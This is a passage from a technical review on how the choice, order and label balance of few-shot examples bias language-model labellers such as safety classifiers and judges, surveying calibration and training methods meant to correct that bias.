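No published experiment appears to vary the choice, order or label balance of few-shot examples, train a safety classifier or reward model on each resulting dataset, and compare the trained models' judgements. Researchers have separately tested the steps that link few-shot examples to a trained model's judgements, so the overall effect is an inference from those results.

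A few studies come close to testing how the choice of exemplars affects the value judgements of models trained on the resulting labels. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) trained classifiers partly on labels from language models, prompted with and without exemplars, for tasks such as sorting news and film reviews. Exemplars sometimes made the results worse, which the paper attributes to choosing them at random, but it did not compare different sets of exemplars. The Skywork-Reward-V2 project trained reward models on labels made with and without retrieved exemplars, but reported only the models' average score, not any shift in their value judgements. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* varied the balance of labels in the exemplars and found a large rise in leniency, but did not train a model on the verdicts.

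The inference that biased exemplars will bias a trained model is strongest for a fixed prompt whose exemplars push every verdict in the same direction. The lenient judge wrongly accepted between a quarter and a third of all answers, a far larger share than the 0.14% of pairs that was enough to create a preference for lists. A classifier trained on such verdicts would very likely become lenient too. The inference is weaker for exemplar order in a preference labeller, because placing the responses at random should turn most of the bias into noise. It is weakest for the exemplars given to a generator, because training experiments have so far shown how synthetic text affects a student model, but not how much of that effect depends on the exemplars.

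## Tests of methods that correct the model's scores

If a prompt's exemplars add roughly the same amount to the log-odds of every request, a developer can subtract that amount from the scores without changing the prompt. To estimate the amount, each method needs one or more reference inputs on which an unbiased model would favour neither label.

### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 a negative and a positive film review as exemplars, followed by the content-free string "N/A" in place of a third review. An unbiased model would give "positive" and "negative" equal probability, but GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%.

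To correct the verdict on a real review $x$, they divided each label's probability by its probability for the empty input and chose the label with the larger result:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid\text{N/A})}$$

If the model rates a review 60% positive, the corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 ≈ 0.97 for "positive" and 0.40/0.382 ≈ 1.05 for "negative", so the verdict changes to "negative". In log-odds, the division becomes a subtraction, 0.405 − 0.481 = −0.076. The correction therefore only moves the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

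The correction takes almost no extra computation, because the developer runs the empty input once per prompt and reuses the result, repeating the run only if the exemplars or their order change. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs because the choice of input affects accuracy. In a test on film reviews with one exemplar, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 69.1% when the input was "the" and to 79.4% when it was "the man."

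The largest reported gain in accuracy was 30 points, for the largest GPT-3 on the news-sorting task AG News (from 43.9% to 73.9%). That prompt contained no exemplars, so the correction must have removed a bias from the label words or the format. With four exemplars, the same model rose from 61.0% to 85.9% on AG News, and the smallest GPT-3 rose from 59.1% to 79.9% on film reviews. The largest GPT-3 already scored 93.6% on film reviews and gained less than a point. In most cases, the correction also made results vary less between sets of exemplars, though by very different amounts. The standard deviation fell from 10.9 points to 1.3 for the largest model on AG News, but only from 10.2 to 7.8 for the smallest on film reviews.

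Contextual calibration can distort safety labels in a way that it doesn't distort labels for film reviews. An empty review is neither positive nor negative, but an empty request is harmless, so a good labeller should call it "safe". Suppose it does so with a probability of 90%, which makes the log-odds of "unsafe" −2.2. Contextual calibration would treat this correct answer as a bias and add 2.2 to the log-odds of "unsafe" for every real request. For the request about the grandmother's email account, the log-odds would rise from −0.41 to 1.79, and the probability of "unsafe" from 40% to 86%.

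### Other reference points

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, describe a variant from 2023 called domain-context calibration, which uses random words in place of the empty input. The developer draws words from the texts in the test set until the string is as long as an average text, and makes 20 such strings. If $r_j$ is the $j$-th string, the reference probability is

$$\hat p(y)=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}p(y\mid r_j)$$

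The developer then divides by $\hat p(y)$ as before. This method also captures biases from a field's vocabulary, but it assumes that scrambled words carry no information about the label. Slurs are offensive in any order, so a toxicity labeller could rightly rate many of the scrambled strings as toxic. The correction would then make the labeller too lenient.

Batch calibration uses the real texts. For two labels, Guo and Yuan write it as subtracting the average log-odds of a batch of $n$ requests:

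$$\ell_{\text{corrected}}(x)=\ell(x)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i)$$

This method needs no artificial inputs or human labels, but it assumes that an unbiased model's log-odds would average zero over the batch. That assumption is reasonable if safe and unsafe requests are equally common and equally clear-cut.

Reif and Schwartz proposed leave-one-out calibration, which uses the exemplars as the reference. The developer takes one exemplar out of the prompt, puts its text in the last slot as if it were new, and records the model's probabilities. The same is done in turn with every other exemplar. If an exemplar stayed in the prompt, the model could simply copy its label. For two labels, the reference is

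$$\hat p(y)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}p(y\mid x_i,C_{-i})+\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i\in U}p(y\mid x_i,C_{-i})\right]$$

where $S$ and $U$ are the safe and unsafe exemplars and $C_{-i}$ is the prompt without exemplar $i$.

Suppose that in the invented prompt the model rates the left-out requests about the knife and the cleaning products 20% and 40% unsafe, and those about the ex and the sister's phone 80% and 90%. The safe pair averages 30% and the unsafe pair 85%, so the midpoint is 57.5%, or log-odds of 0.30. With only four exemplars, this is a rough estimate of their push. If the true push is 0.8 and has moved the grandmother's account to 0.39, subtracting 0.30 leaves 0.09, which is still barely "unsafe".

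Leave-one-out calibration doesn't depend on how common unsafe requests are, because each label counts equally in the average. But it requires the exemplars to be labelled correctly and the shorter prompts to have about the same bias as the full one. Removing a safe exemplar leaves a prompt with mostly unsafe ones, and vice versa, but these two effects should roughly cancel in the average.

### Results on 279 tasks

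Reif and Schwartz tested these methods on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They used ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families, half of them instruction-tuned, meaning further trained to follow instructions. Since accuracy can improve while a model still neglects one class, they also measured bias directly, in two ways. BiasScore is the distance between the model's average probabilities and an even split:

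$$\text{BiasScore}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|\bar p(y)-\frac{1}{|Y|}\right|$$

Here $|Y|$ is the number of labels, and $\bar p(y)$ is an average in which every true class has equal weight. The other measure, the relative standard deviation (RSD), compares the accuracy $a_y$ on each class with the overall accuracy $a$:

$$\text{RSD}=\frac{1}{a}\sqrt{\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y}(a_y-a)^2}$$

A labeller that gives every request a 55% probability of being unsafe has a BiasScore of 0.05, but it always answers "unsafe". On a balanced test set, it gets every unsafe request right and every safe one wrong, which gives an RSD of 1.

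For the Llama 2 models, RSD was at least 0.6 with two exemplars or none, and around 0.9 without instruction tuning. With eight exemplars it was still about 0.4, and adding more hardly lowered it. The other models showed similar trends.

Contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all. In instruction-tuned models, it often lowered performance and made the bias substantially worse. Domain-context calibration helped considerably when models had few or no examples, but mostly failed in instruction-tuned models given eight or more. Reif and Schwartz suspect that empty or scrambled inputs differ too much from the carefully prepared texts used in instruction tuning to reveal a model's bias on real inputs.

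Leave-one-out calibration clearly beat both other methods with 8 or 16 exemplars, and often matched the better of them with four. It performed nearly as well as fine-tuning a small add-on to the model for each task, with less remaining bias and far less computation. RSD was still considerable after the correction.

The choice of exemplars had a large effect on bias. Reif and Schwartz gave Llama 2 7B five sets of eight exemplars per task. RSD averaged 0.35 with the least biased set for each task and 1.10 with the most biased. Performance was negatively correlated with RSD (−0.74).

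Label balance seemed to matter much less. On 197 two-class tasks with eight exemplars, bias grew noticeably only when at least seven exemplars had the same label. This looks inconsistent with *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, in which a judge accepted far too many answers when three of its four exemplars were acceptances. Averaging may explain part of the difference. For every uneven split, Reif and Schwartz averaged results over two exemplar sets, one with more of the first label and one with more of the second. If a model already leans towards the first label, one set strengthens the lean and the other weakens it, so the average can stay flat even when each set shifts the verdicts considerably.

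### Repairing collapsed models

With eight exemplars, 45 of Guo and Yuan's 86 combinations of model and label words collapsed, and they applied the corrections to these. Contextual calibration and domain-context calibration each rebalanced 16 of the 45. Batch calibration, which works by subtraction, rebalanced all 45 and restored accuracy in 36.

The figure of 45 out of 45 is weak evidence that the correction works. Guo and Yuan counted verdicts as balanced if neither label made up more than 80% of them. Subtracting the average always puts some requests above zero and some below, so only a very lopsided distribution would fail this test. The recoveries in accuracy are more informative, because in the nine combinations where accuracy did not recover, the corrected scores contained no usable information about the input.

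Half of the test inputs belonged to each class, so the assumption behind batch calibration held in this experiment. The method also needs a batch of inputs before it can correct any of them. Guo and Yuan therefore treat it as a way to locate the bias rather than as a fix for a system in use.

Contextual calibration mostly failed because the empty inputs revealed only part of the bias. Guo and Yuan compared the log-odds for empty inputs with the average log-odds for real ones in the 38 most severe collapses. When the empty-input value was less than 55% of the real-input average, contextual calibration worked in none of 18 cases. When it was at least 80%, the correction worked in four of five cases. Adding exemplars could also make a successful correction fail. For the diffusion model LLaDA-Base with the labels "positive" and "negative", the correction worked with up to 16 exemplars, but with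 24 the model again classified every input as positive.

With "safe" and "unsafe" as the label words, contextual calibration moved Llama-3 towards balance at every number of exemplars, but moved Qwen3.5 towards balance only when there were many. It barely moved iLLaDA. When Guo and Yuan built the correction into LLaDA-Base's text generation, it made a reasonably balanced model much worse. With four exemplars, the share of "safe" answers fell from 59.5% to 22.5%. This would be expected if the model sensibly classified the empty inputs as safe.

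Another test used news topics with four label words instead of two. Batch calibration repaired 824 of the 894 collapsed cases, and contextual calibration repaired 49.

### Comparisons from 2026

The strongest of the newer corrections relies on a small labelled sample. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, subtract an average as batch calibration does, but they calculate it from questions with known answers, with equal numbers from each class. About 100 such questions were enough for a stable correction. Across 12 open models and ten datasets, the method reduced bias on average and raised or maintained accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, with two exemplars in the prompt, accuracy changed as follows:

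| Task | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch | Labelled sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, yes or no | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Arithmetic, yes or no | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| Social science, four options | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

No method was best in every test, but contextual calibration was the riskiest. With it, this model lost 9.5 to 14 points on four sets of multiple-choice questions, although there had been little bias to correct. The instruction-tuned version lost at most 1.7 points. Bhatt and Ivanova balanced all their datasets by class, which again favoured batch calibration.

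The models leaned moderately towards "No" on the yes-no questions. Recency bias can't explain this, because the second of the two examples always had the answer "Yes". A developer who assumed a recency bias and corrected for it by hand would have made the models answer "No" even more often.

Corrections rarely carried over to a different setting. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, and 10% of those between models or between prompt formats. They didn't test transfer between sets of exemplars in the same format, but a developer who changes the exemplars would be wise to re-estimate the correction.

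Contextual calibration slightly worsened results for ranked labels, such as a scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested it with Qwen3-8B on five datasets, two of which concern hateful and offensive posts, and average accuracy fell by 2.9 points. They also reversed the numbering of the labels, so that 1 stood for the top of the scale instead of the bottom. The share of verdicts that this changed was 3.3 points higher with the correction than without it. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, tested contextual and batch calibration on finding signs of faults in computer logs, a task in which uncorrected models can call nearly everything an anomaly. Neither method consistently made the verdicts more balanced.

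Zhao and colleagues' large gains therefore seem to occur mainly with older models and on tasks with a strong bias. All of these comparisons evaluate only the corrected verdicts. Bhatt and Ivanova suggest training on corrected probabilities, but none of the groups tested whether a model trained on corrected labels judges differently.

### When most requests are safe

Test sets usually contain equal numbers of each class, but real requests to a chatbot are mostly harmless. Suppose a developer labels 100 requests, 95 of them safe. The labeller has no bias and gets every one right. Of the safe requests, 60 are obvious and 35 are closer to the line. The average log-odds for "unsafe" are

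$$\frac{60(-2.5)+35(-1)+5(2)}{100}=-1.75$$

Batch calibration treats this average as bias and adds 1.75 to every score:

| Requests | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 safe, obvious | −2.5 | −0.75 | safe |
| 35 safe, less obvious | −1 | 0.75 | unsafe (wrong) |
| 5 unsafe | 2 | 3.75 | unsafe |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 65%, and seven of every eight requests marked "unsafe" are harmless. A safety classifier trained on these labels would learn to refuse the less obvious safe requests.

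The corrected scores would be the same if the labeller did have a bias, because exemplars that raised every score by 1.2 would also raise the average by 1.2. Batch calibration removes any constant bias, but it also removes the information that most requests are safe.

Imbalance causes this damage only when some cases are less clear than others. If all 95 safe requests had log-odds of −2, the average would be −1.8 and each safe request's corrected score would be −0.2, so no verdict would change. Testing batch calibration on obvious cases could therefore make it look harmless.

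Averaging within each class first avoids the problem. In the example, the safe requests average −1.95 and the unsafe ones 2, so the midpoint is 0.03, and subtracting it changes nothing. With a push of 1.2, the midpoint would be 1.23, and subtracting it would remove the push. Leave-one-out calibration and Bhatt and Ivanova's labelled sample are both based on this idea.

The correction requires someone to find and label enough unsafe cases. A balanced sample of 100 needs 50 of them. For a harm as rare as self-harm was in OpenAI's prompts, finding 50 would mean reading about 125,000 prompts. A developer could have a model write the unsafe half instead, but the correction would then depend on texts that may not resemble real requests.

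Synthetic datasets seem better suited to batch calibration, because the developer decides how many texts of each class to request. But the generator may not produce the requested mix. In ToxiGen, the true share of toxic sentences seems to be nearer 30% than the intended 50%. Batch calibration would push a labeller's verdicts on such a set towards an even split, and many harmless sentences about minorities would stay wrongly labelled as toxic.

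The assumption is much safer for preference labels. If a developer puts each pair of responses in random order, the better response will be "A" about half the time, so the log-odds of "A" should average zero. Subtracting the observed average from each score would remove a constant bias towards "A" or "B" caused by the exemplars. It would not remove a preference for longer or more cautious responses, and neither would showing each pair in both orders.

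### Errors that a shift leaves in place

All of these methods move the cut-off between two labels without changing how the model ranks the cases, so they can't correct a wrong ranking. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, give the example of a model that labels only 30% of two-class cases correctly because it tends to rank them in reverse. Moving the cut-off raises its accuracy to 50% at best, which is no better than guessing.

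They propose multiplying the log-odds by a factor as well:

$$\ell_{\text{corrected}}(x)=w\,\ell(x)+b$$

A negative $w$ reverses the order of the cases. Gundem and colleagues estimate $w$ and $b$ from the exemplars alone, by repeatedly leaving some out and checking the model's verdicts on the ones left out. On film reviews with five grades and eight exemplars, this raised a Qwen model's accuracy from about 25% to 44%. Because estimates from so few exemplars could easily be wrong, Gundem and colleagues also limit how far the correction can depart from the model's own scores.

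For value judgements, a negative $w$ would mean that eight exemplars reverse the model's whole ranking of what is harmful. The reversal could be correct if the policy is unusual, or it could arise because the developer happened to pick eight odd cases.

Neither version removes a bias that affects only certain topics. Suppose the exemplars add 1 to the log-odds of requests about relatives, which make up a fifth of the batch, and nothing to the rest. The batch average rises by 0.2. After batch calibration, requests about relatives are still 0.8 too high, and the others, which had no error before, are 0.2 too low.

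### Calibration in the other sense

Zhao and colleagues used "calibration" to mean correcting a model's scores, which they compared to zeroing a weighing scale before use. Researchers more often use the word for the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, as Bai and colleagues did when they assessed their soft labels.

A model's confidence can be well calibrated even if the model favours one label, and the reverse is also possible. On a test set that is half safe, a labeller that calls every request unsafe with 51% confidence is useless, but its confidence is almost perfectly calibrated. Another labeller may favour neither label and still be right on only 70% of the verdicts it gives with 95% confidence.

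In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) trained a small separate network to estimate how likely a model's answer is to be correct. The network bases its estimate on how well the model predicts each exemplar's label from the exemplars before it. It worked for models and tasks that were not used to train it. With randomly chosen exemplars, it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 25.7% to 7.2% for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. On WildGuard, a dataset for safety moderation, the gap fell from 46.5% to 9.3%.

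The same experiment tested a method that estimates the prompt's bias from held-out exemplars, much like leave-one-out calibration. The method widened the average gap from 25.7% to 27.8%. Dhar and colleagues suggest that such corrections can do harm when the exemplars are not representative.

Their own method rescales the model's confidence but keeps its chosen label. If a developer stores only the chosen labels, the method leaves the training data unchanged, including any verdicts that the exemplars have flipped. It could still help by making soft labels less extreme or by identifying verdicts that a person should check.

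### Where developers can apply a correction

Every method in this section needs the probabilities of the label words. Open models provide them, but companies that offer a model only through an online service often restrict or withhold them. A developer can instead estimate them by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers, though Bhatt and Ivanova expect this to be less precise. With 20 answers and a true probability of 60%, the estimated log-odds would typically be off by about 0.5, more than half of the invented push of 0.8. If all 20 answers were "safe", the estimated log-odds would be infinite.

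Large models still need a correction. Wang and colleagues showed ten of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25 examples and then asked them to grade film reviews on a five-point scale. Across four orders of the same examples, the share of grades that changed at least once ranged from 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 33% for Llama 4 Maverick. The models always gave their most probable answer, which should have removed most of the randomness, but Wang and colleagues did not repeat the same order to check.

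Written reasoning also makes scores hard to correct, because it usually leaves the label's probability close to 0 or 1, as it did for Bai and colleagues. Subtracting 0.8 from log-odds of 4.6 only lowers the probability from 99% to 98%. If the exemplars have biased the verdict, they have done so through the reasoning, which the correction doesn't change. An empty input wouldn't help estimate the bias, because the model would presumably write that there is no request to judge. Switching the reasoning off may not be enough, since most of the ten models still produced hidden text before their one-character answers, sometimes hundreds of tokens.

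Free text has no short list of labels whose scores can be rebalanced. When GPT-3 completed a factual statement or copied a detail from a sentence, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token, because that token nearly determined the rest of the answer. This worked for answers of a word or two, although the gains in fact retrieval with four exemplars were under 2 points. Guo and Yuan built contextual calibration into the generation process of three diffusion models, and it cleanly repaired 4 of 96 conditions. In one of the others, the share of answers that matched neither label rose from 1% to 23%. When a generator writes whole requests, a developer can't correct its choice of topic or tone at any single token.

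The correct balance of verdicts on value questions is often unknown. A developer who knew that 5% of requests violate a policy could set the cut-off so that the labeller flags 5%. But if the labeller flags 30% of requests about dead relatives' accounts, the developer can't tell from the scores alone whether that share reflects the exemplars or a defensible view of privacy. The same problem arises with the dilemmas in *Right vs. Right*, where truth conflicts with loyalty. Batch calibration would push the verdicts towards an even split between the two values, but nobody has shown that an even split is correct.

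## Tests of methods that change the prompt, the data or the training

A developer who can't correct a model's scores can instead change the prompt, retrain the model that labels or writes the data, or repair the data and the model trained on it.

### Balancing the exemplars

The easiest remedy is to show equal numbers of examples with each label, as *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* recommends for judges. In its experiment on answers about videos, balanced sets kept the judge's acceptance rate within 2.5 points of the human rate.

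The judge's individual verdicts remained poor even with balanced exemplars. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.69 between the two human annotators but only 0.17 to 0.36 between the judge and people. Balancing fixed the judge's leniency because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out in the acceptance rate.

The order of the exemplars can still bias a model when the labels are balanced. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 leaned towards "negative" after two positive exemplars followed by two negative ones. A developer could use each balanced set in two orders that end on different labels, much as labellers can see each pair of responses in both orders. Neither balancing the labels nor varying their order removes a preference that comes from the label words. In Guo and Yuan's tests, Qwen3.5 called every request unsafe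 after four safe and four unsafe exemplars.

### Fresh exemplars and votes

Drawing new exemplars for each request scatters the errors that a fixed prompt would repeat in every label. Take many requests like the one about the grandmother's email account, with unbiased log-odds of −0.41, and suppose the push varies from draw to draw along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. The share of requests labelled "unsafe" depends on the average push:

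| Average push | One draw per request | Majority vote of five draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 82% |

When the average push is zero, 30% of the labels are wrong, and voting removes almost half of these errors. When it is 0.8, each draw is more likely to be wrong than right, so voting makes the labels worse.

More draws do not remove a bias that every draw shares, and balancing the labels removes only the part caused by uneven labels. How much of the bias is shared depends on what the developer varies. Shuffling the same four examples leaves their content and label balance the same in every prompt. Drawing from a larger pool varies the content but keeps the label words, the format and any slant in the pool.

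Researchers have built such averages in several ways. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) shuffles the exemplars into five orders, adds up each label's probability and picks the label with the largest sum. A developer without access to probabilities can pick the most common of the five answers instead. *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (2023) describes varying the exemplars and their order, the wording of the prompt, or both. *Mind Your Format* (2024) averages over prompt wordings, and for most models accuracy peaked with four or five. These methods are for ordinary prediction tasks, so their results provide little evidence about moral verdicts or about models trained on the averaged labels.

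Testing several draws of exemplars also helps a developer avoid choosing a prompt because of one lucky result. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, adding the first exemplar drawn appeared to improve the video model's score on NExT-QA by 16.1 points, but the average gain over five draws was 5.9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper recommends reporting the average and spread over at least four draws.

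Labelling each request five times and taking a vote costs five times as much, while drawing fresh examples once per request adds almost no cost. A student model trained on a large dataset averages over similar requests, so fresh draws alone bring much of the benefit. Voting makes more sense when each verdict matters individually, as in a test set. A split vote is also a sign that a person should check the request.

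### Searching for a good order

A developer can look for the best order of few-shot examples instead of averaging over orders. Li and colleagues tried 128 random orders on up to 1,000 labelled development examples, chose the order with the highest accuracy, and tested it on 500 other examples. They averaged each order's results over ten sets of few-shot examples to find an order that worked across sets.

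In classification, trying 16 to 32 orders of the examples was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order, chosen using the test answers. On tasks such as mathematics, where the model writes its answer freely, trying 64 to 100 orders reached over 95%. Using more than about 250 development examples brought little further improvement.

The 98% figure is less impressive than it sounds. With a typical standard deviation of 2 points between orders, the best of 128 would score about 5 points above the average. If the best order scored 80%, an arbitrary one would score about 75%, which is already 94% of the best. The search still adds a few points, but the developer has to repeat it for each dataset, since the best order for one set of mathematics problems gave no advantage on another.

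Reordering can't fix a bad set of exemplars either. *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2022) tested 30 random sequences of four exemplars with GPT-2 and concluded that reordering alone did not remove the instability. Even after contextual calibration, accuracy on the news-sorting task AG News ranged from 26.1% to 79.5%, depending on the exemplars. The study also calls its reordering results highly optimistic, because a developer with only a few labelled examples has no development set for choosing an order.

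With 16 exemplars there are about 21 trillion orders, so random search sees almost none of them. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, use the results of earlier trials to guide later ones. Each exemplar $i$ has a score $\theta_i$, and the method fills the prompt one position at a time, choosing among the remaining exemplars with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. If $\pi_r$ is the exemplar in position $r$, the probability of a whole order is

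$$\Pr(\pi)=\prod_{r=1}^{n}\frac{e^{\theta_{\pi_r}}}{\sum_{j=r}^{n}e^{\theta_{\pi_j}}}$$

Batorski and Swoboda use the Plackett–Luce model, a standard model of rankings. All scores start at zero, so every order is equally likely at first. They draw a batch of orders, measure their accuracy on labelled examples, keep the best fifth, and adjust the scores to make those orders more likely. After several rounds, they draw a few final orders and pick the one that is most accurate on separate labelled examples.

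One set of scores can't express a rule such as "if the knife comes first, the sister's phone should come second". Batorski and Swoboda therefore also combine four sets of scores. With this version, average accuracy over five classification tasks was as follows:

| Model | Exemplars | Original order | Best of random orders | Learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 71.2% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
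| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 73.4% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 70.7% | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 73.5% | 77.0% | 78.7% |

Random search tried as many orders as the learned method and did nearly as well with four exemplars, which have only 24 possible orders. The gains also depended on the task. With 16 exemplars, the learned order raised Qwen's accuracy at separating subjective from objective sentences from 76.6% to 85.2%, but left its accuracy on film reviews unchanged at 91.8%.

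Batorski and Swoboda also tested a method by Lu and colleagues that chooses an order from the model's own label probabilities, without human labels. It gained nothing on average for Qwen with 4 or 16 exemplars and about one point for Llama. Another method, which scores orders by the distribution of the model's predicted labels on unlabelled texts, did better. For Qwen with 16 exemplars it reached 74.8%, level with random search, though the learned order still did better. Like Li and colleagues, Batorski and Swoboda used ordinary benchmarks and did not train another model on the resulting labels.

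### Who supplies the development labels

On a value question, a search over the order of few-shot examples finds the order that makes the model agree most with whoever labelled the development examples. Suppose a developer has 250 labelled requests, of which 225 are so clear that the model gets them right with any order. The model labels the other 25 unsafe with order A and safe with order B.

If the people labelling the requests consider 15 of the 25 borderline ones unsafe, order A scores 96% and order B 94%. If a different group considers only 10 of them unsafe, the scores are reversed. Choosing the higher-scoring order therefore determines the label of every borderline request in the dataset, even though the two-point gap looks like a technical finding. Leaving out the borderline requests wouldn't help, because both orders score the same on the rest.

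Lupo, Magnusson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Level Text Coding with LLMs*, chose an order for labels that require this kind of interpretation. They had GPT-3 sort sentences from Swedish parliamentary documents by how they describe the father's role, with labels such as "passive" and "active positive caring". Three of the researchers independently labelled 350 sentences to provide the standard, and F1 between their labels averaged only 50 to 60 on the study's three labelling tasks.

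Lupo and colleagues tried three random orders of 15 exemplars. GPT-3's average kappa with the three researchers was 0.494, 0.483 and 0.466, and they used the best order in their other experiments. They did not consider the effect of order significant, and the differences are small compared with the researchers' disagreements with each other. With three other researchers, a different order might have scored best. Lupo and colleagues suggest checking the finished labels on new sentences, which would show whether the chosen order had merely suited the first 350. But if the same three researchers did the checking, it would not show whether other people shared their interpretation.

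A developer could run the search separately with labels from several groups of people. If every group's labels produce the same order, the choice is probably safe. If not, the developer has to decide whose judgement the training data should follow, and can't use an accuracy score to settle it.

### Training the labeller to ignore order

A developer with access to a model's weights can train it to depend less on the order of the exemplars. One way is to shuffle them randomly during training, but this rarely produces the orders that cause the most trouble.

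Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, train a second, smaller network to find those orders. It looks at the exemplars and the new input and proposes an order that should make the language model fail. The language model then trains on that order, and the two take turns improving. In simplified form, with exemplars $p$, a new input $x$ and a correct answer $y$, the goal is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{loss}_\theta(\pi\cdot p,\,x,\,y)\right]$$

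where $\theta$ stands for the language model's weights and $\pi$ for the order. After training, the developer discards the smaller network, so labelling costs no more than before.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,950 examples from 13 tasks and tested it on four others. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with reference answers. The worst case takes the lowest score over all orders for each test item:

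| Exemplars | Training | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 57.3 | 49.4 |
| 2 | Random shuffling | 57.5 | 48.6 |
| 2 | PEARL | 62.9 | 56.4 |
| 4 | Ordinary | 59.7 | 30.6 |
| 4 | Random shuffling | 57.7 | 31.8 |
| 4 | PEARL | 63.1 | 39.6 |

PEARL raised worst-case performance by 14% with two examples and 29% with four, and it also raised average performance. But the order of the examples remained a serious problem. With four examples, the gap between average and worst-case performance shrank only from 29.1 points to 23.5.

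The test task closest to a safe-or-unsafe decision is CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Random shuffling and PEARL had the same worst-case scores on CoLA (56.0 with three exemplars and 52.0 with four), although PEARL had the better average. Each task had only 100 test items, so a difference of a few points on one task means little.

Shuffling can also make a model consistently wrong. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on eight shuffled copies of each training example. They measured consistency by how many of the eight orders gave the most common answer. Consistency was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in 12 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, but accuracy was lower in 14.

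Their alternative, dual-group advantage optimisation, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each question under eight orders, and each answer earns a reward $R$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The method makes two comparisons. One sets the average reward for the question, $\bar R_{\text{question}}$, against the average for the whole batch, $\bar R_{\text{batch}}$, and so favours questions that the model gets right under most orders. The other sets each answer against the other answers to the same question. The weighted sum determines how strongly training encourages the answer:

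$$A=\alpha\,(\bar R_{\text{question}}-\bar R_{\text{batch}})+(1-\alpha)\,(R-\bar R_{\text{question}})$$

Consistently wrong answers earn nothing, so the model can't gain by giving the same mistake under every order. Chu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, and at that value $\bar R_{\text{question}}$ cancels:

$$A=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(R-\bar R_{\text{batch}})$$

The method therefore reinforces a correct answer equally whether the model was right under all seven of the other orders or none of them. At this setting, it rewards accuracy across many orders and has no separate reward for stability. Stability follows because a model that is right under every order is also consistent.

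Accuracy rose in all 15 combinations, by 0.05 to 3.8 points, and consistency rose in 14. Most of the larger gains were on tasks where the shuffled items were documents. On film reviews with 16 exemplars, ordinary fine-tuning already gave 97 to 99% consistency, so there was little room for improvement. Qwen2.5-3B's consistency improved most there, from 97.3% to 99.4%, and its accuracy stayed practically the same.

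PEARL and dual-group advantage optimisation have been evaluated on ordinary benchmarks, but not on value judgements or by training student models on the resulting labels. Both need correct answers to train on, which raises the same question about whose judgement counts. Neither targets the label balance or content of the exemplars. A labeller whose judgements stay the same when its exemplars are reordered can still be too strict because three of the four are labelled unsafe.

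### Human examples in the training set

A developer can add human-written data to the labeller's output instead of improving the labeller. Ashok and May replaced varying shares of the human examples in eight fact-checking and question-answering datasets with synthetic ones, kept the total number the same, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each mixture. Performance usually fell only slightly until 90% of the data was synthetic, then dropped considerably.

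A closer test of replacing the last few per cent of human data used 5,000 examples in total, or 500 for the smallest dataset. Models trained on 125 human and 4,875 synthetic examples reliably outperformed models trained on synthetic data alone. The improvement also appeared with other generators, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with other student models.

Ashok and May also estimated how many extra synthetic examples would help as much as 200 human ones. For WANLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the average estimate was about 17,700, or 88 for each human example. As a rule of thumb, a human preference label costs about ten times as much as a model's, and at that ratio the human examples would be much cheaper. For FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the median estimate was only 237, so synthetic examples would be cheaper.

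This experiment tested downstream training, but not on value judgements. It also gives little reason to expect that including 2.5% human data would correct a bias caused by the few-shot examples. Ashok and May compared the errors of models trained on human and on synthetic data but found no general pattern, so it is unclear what the human data contributed.

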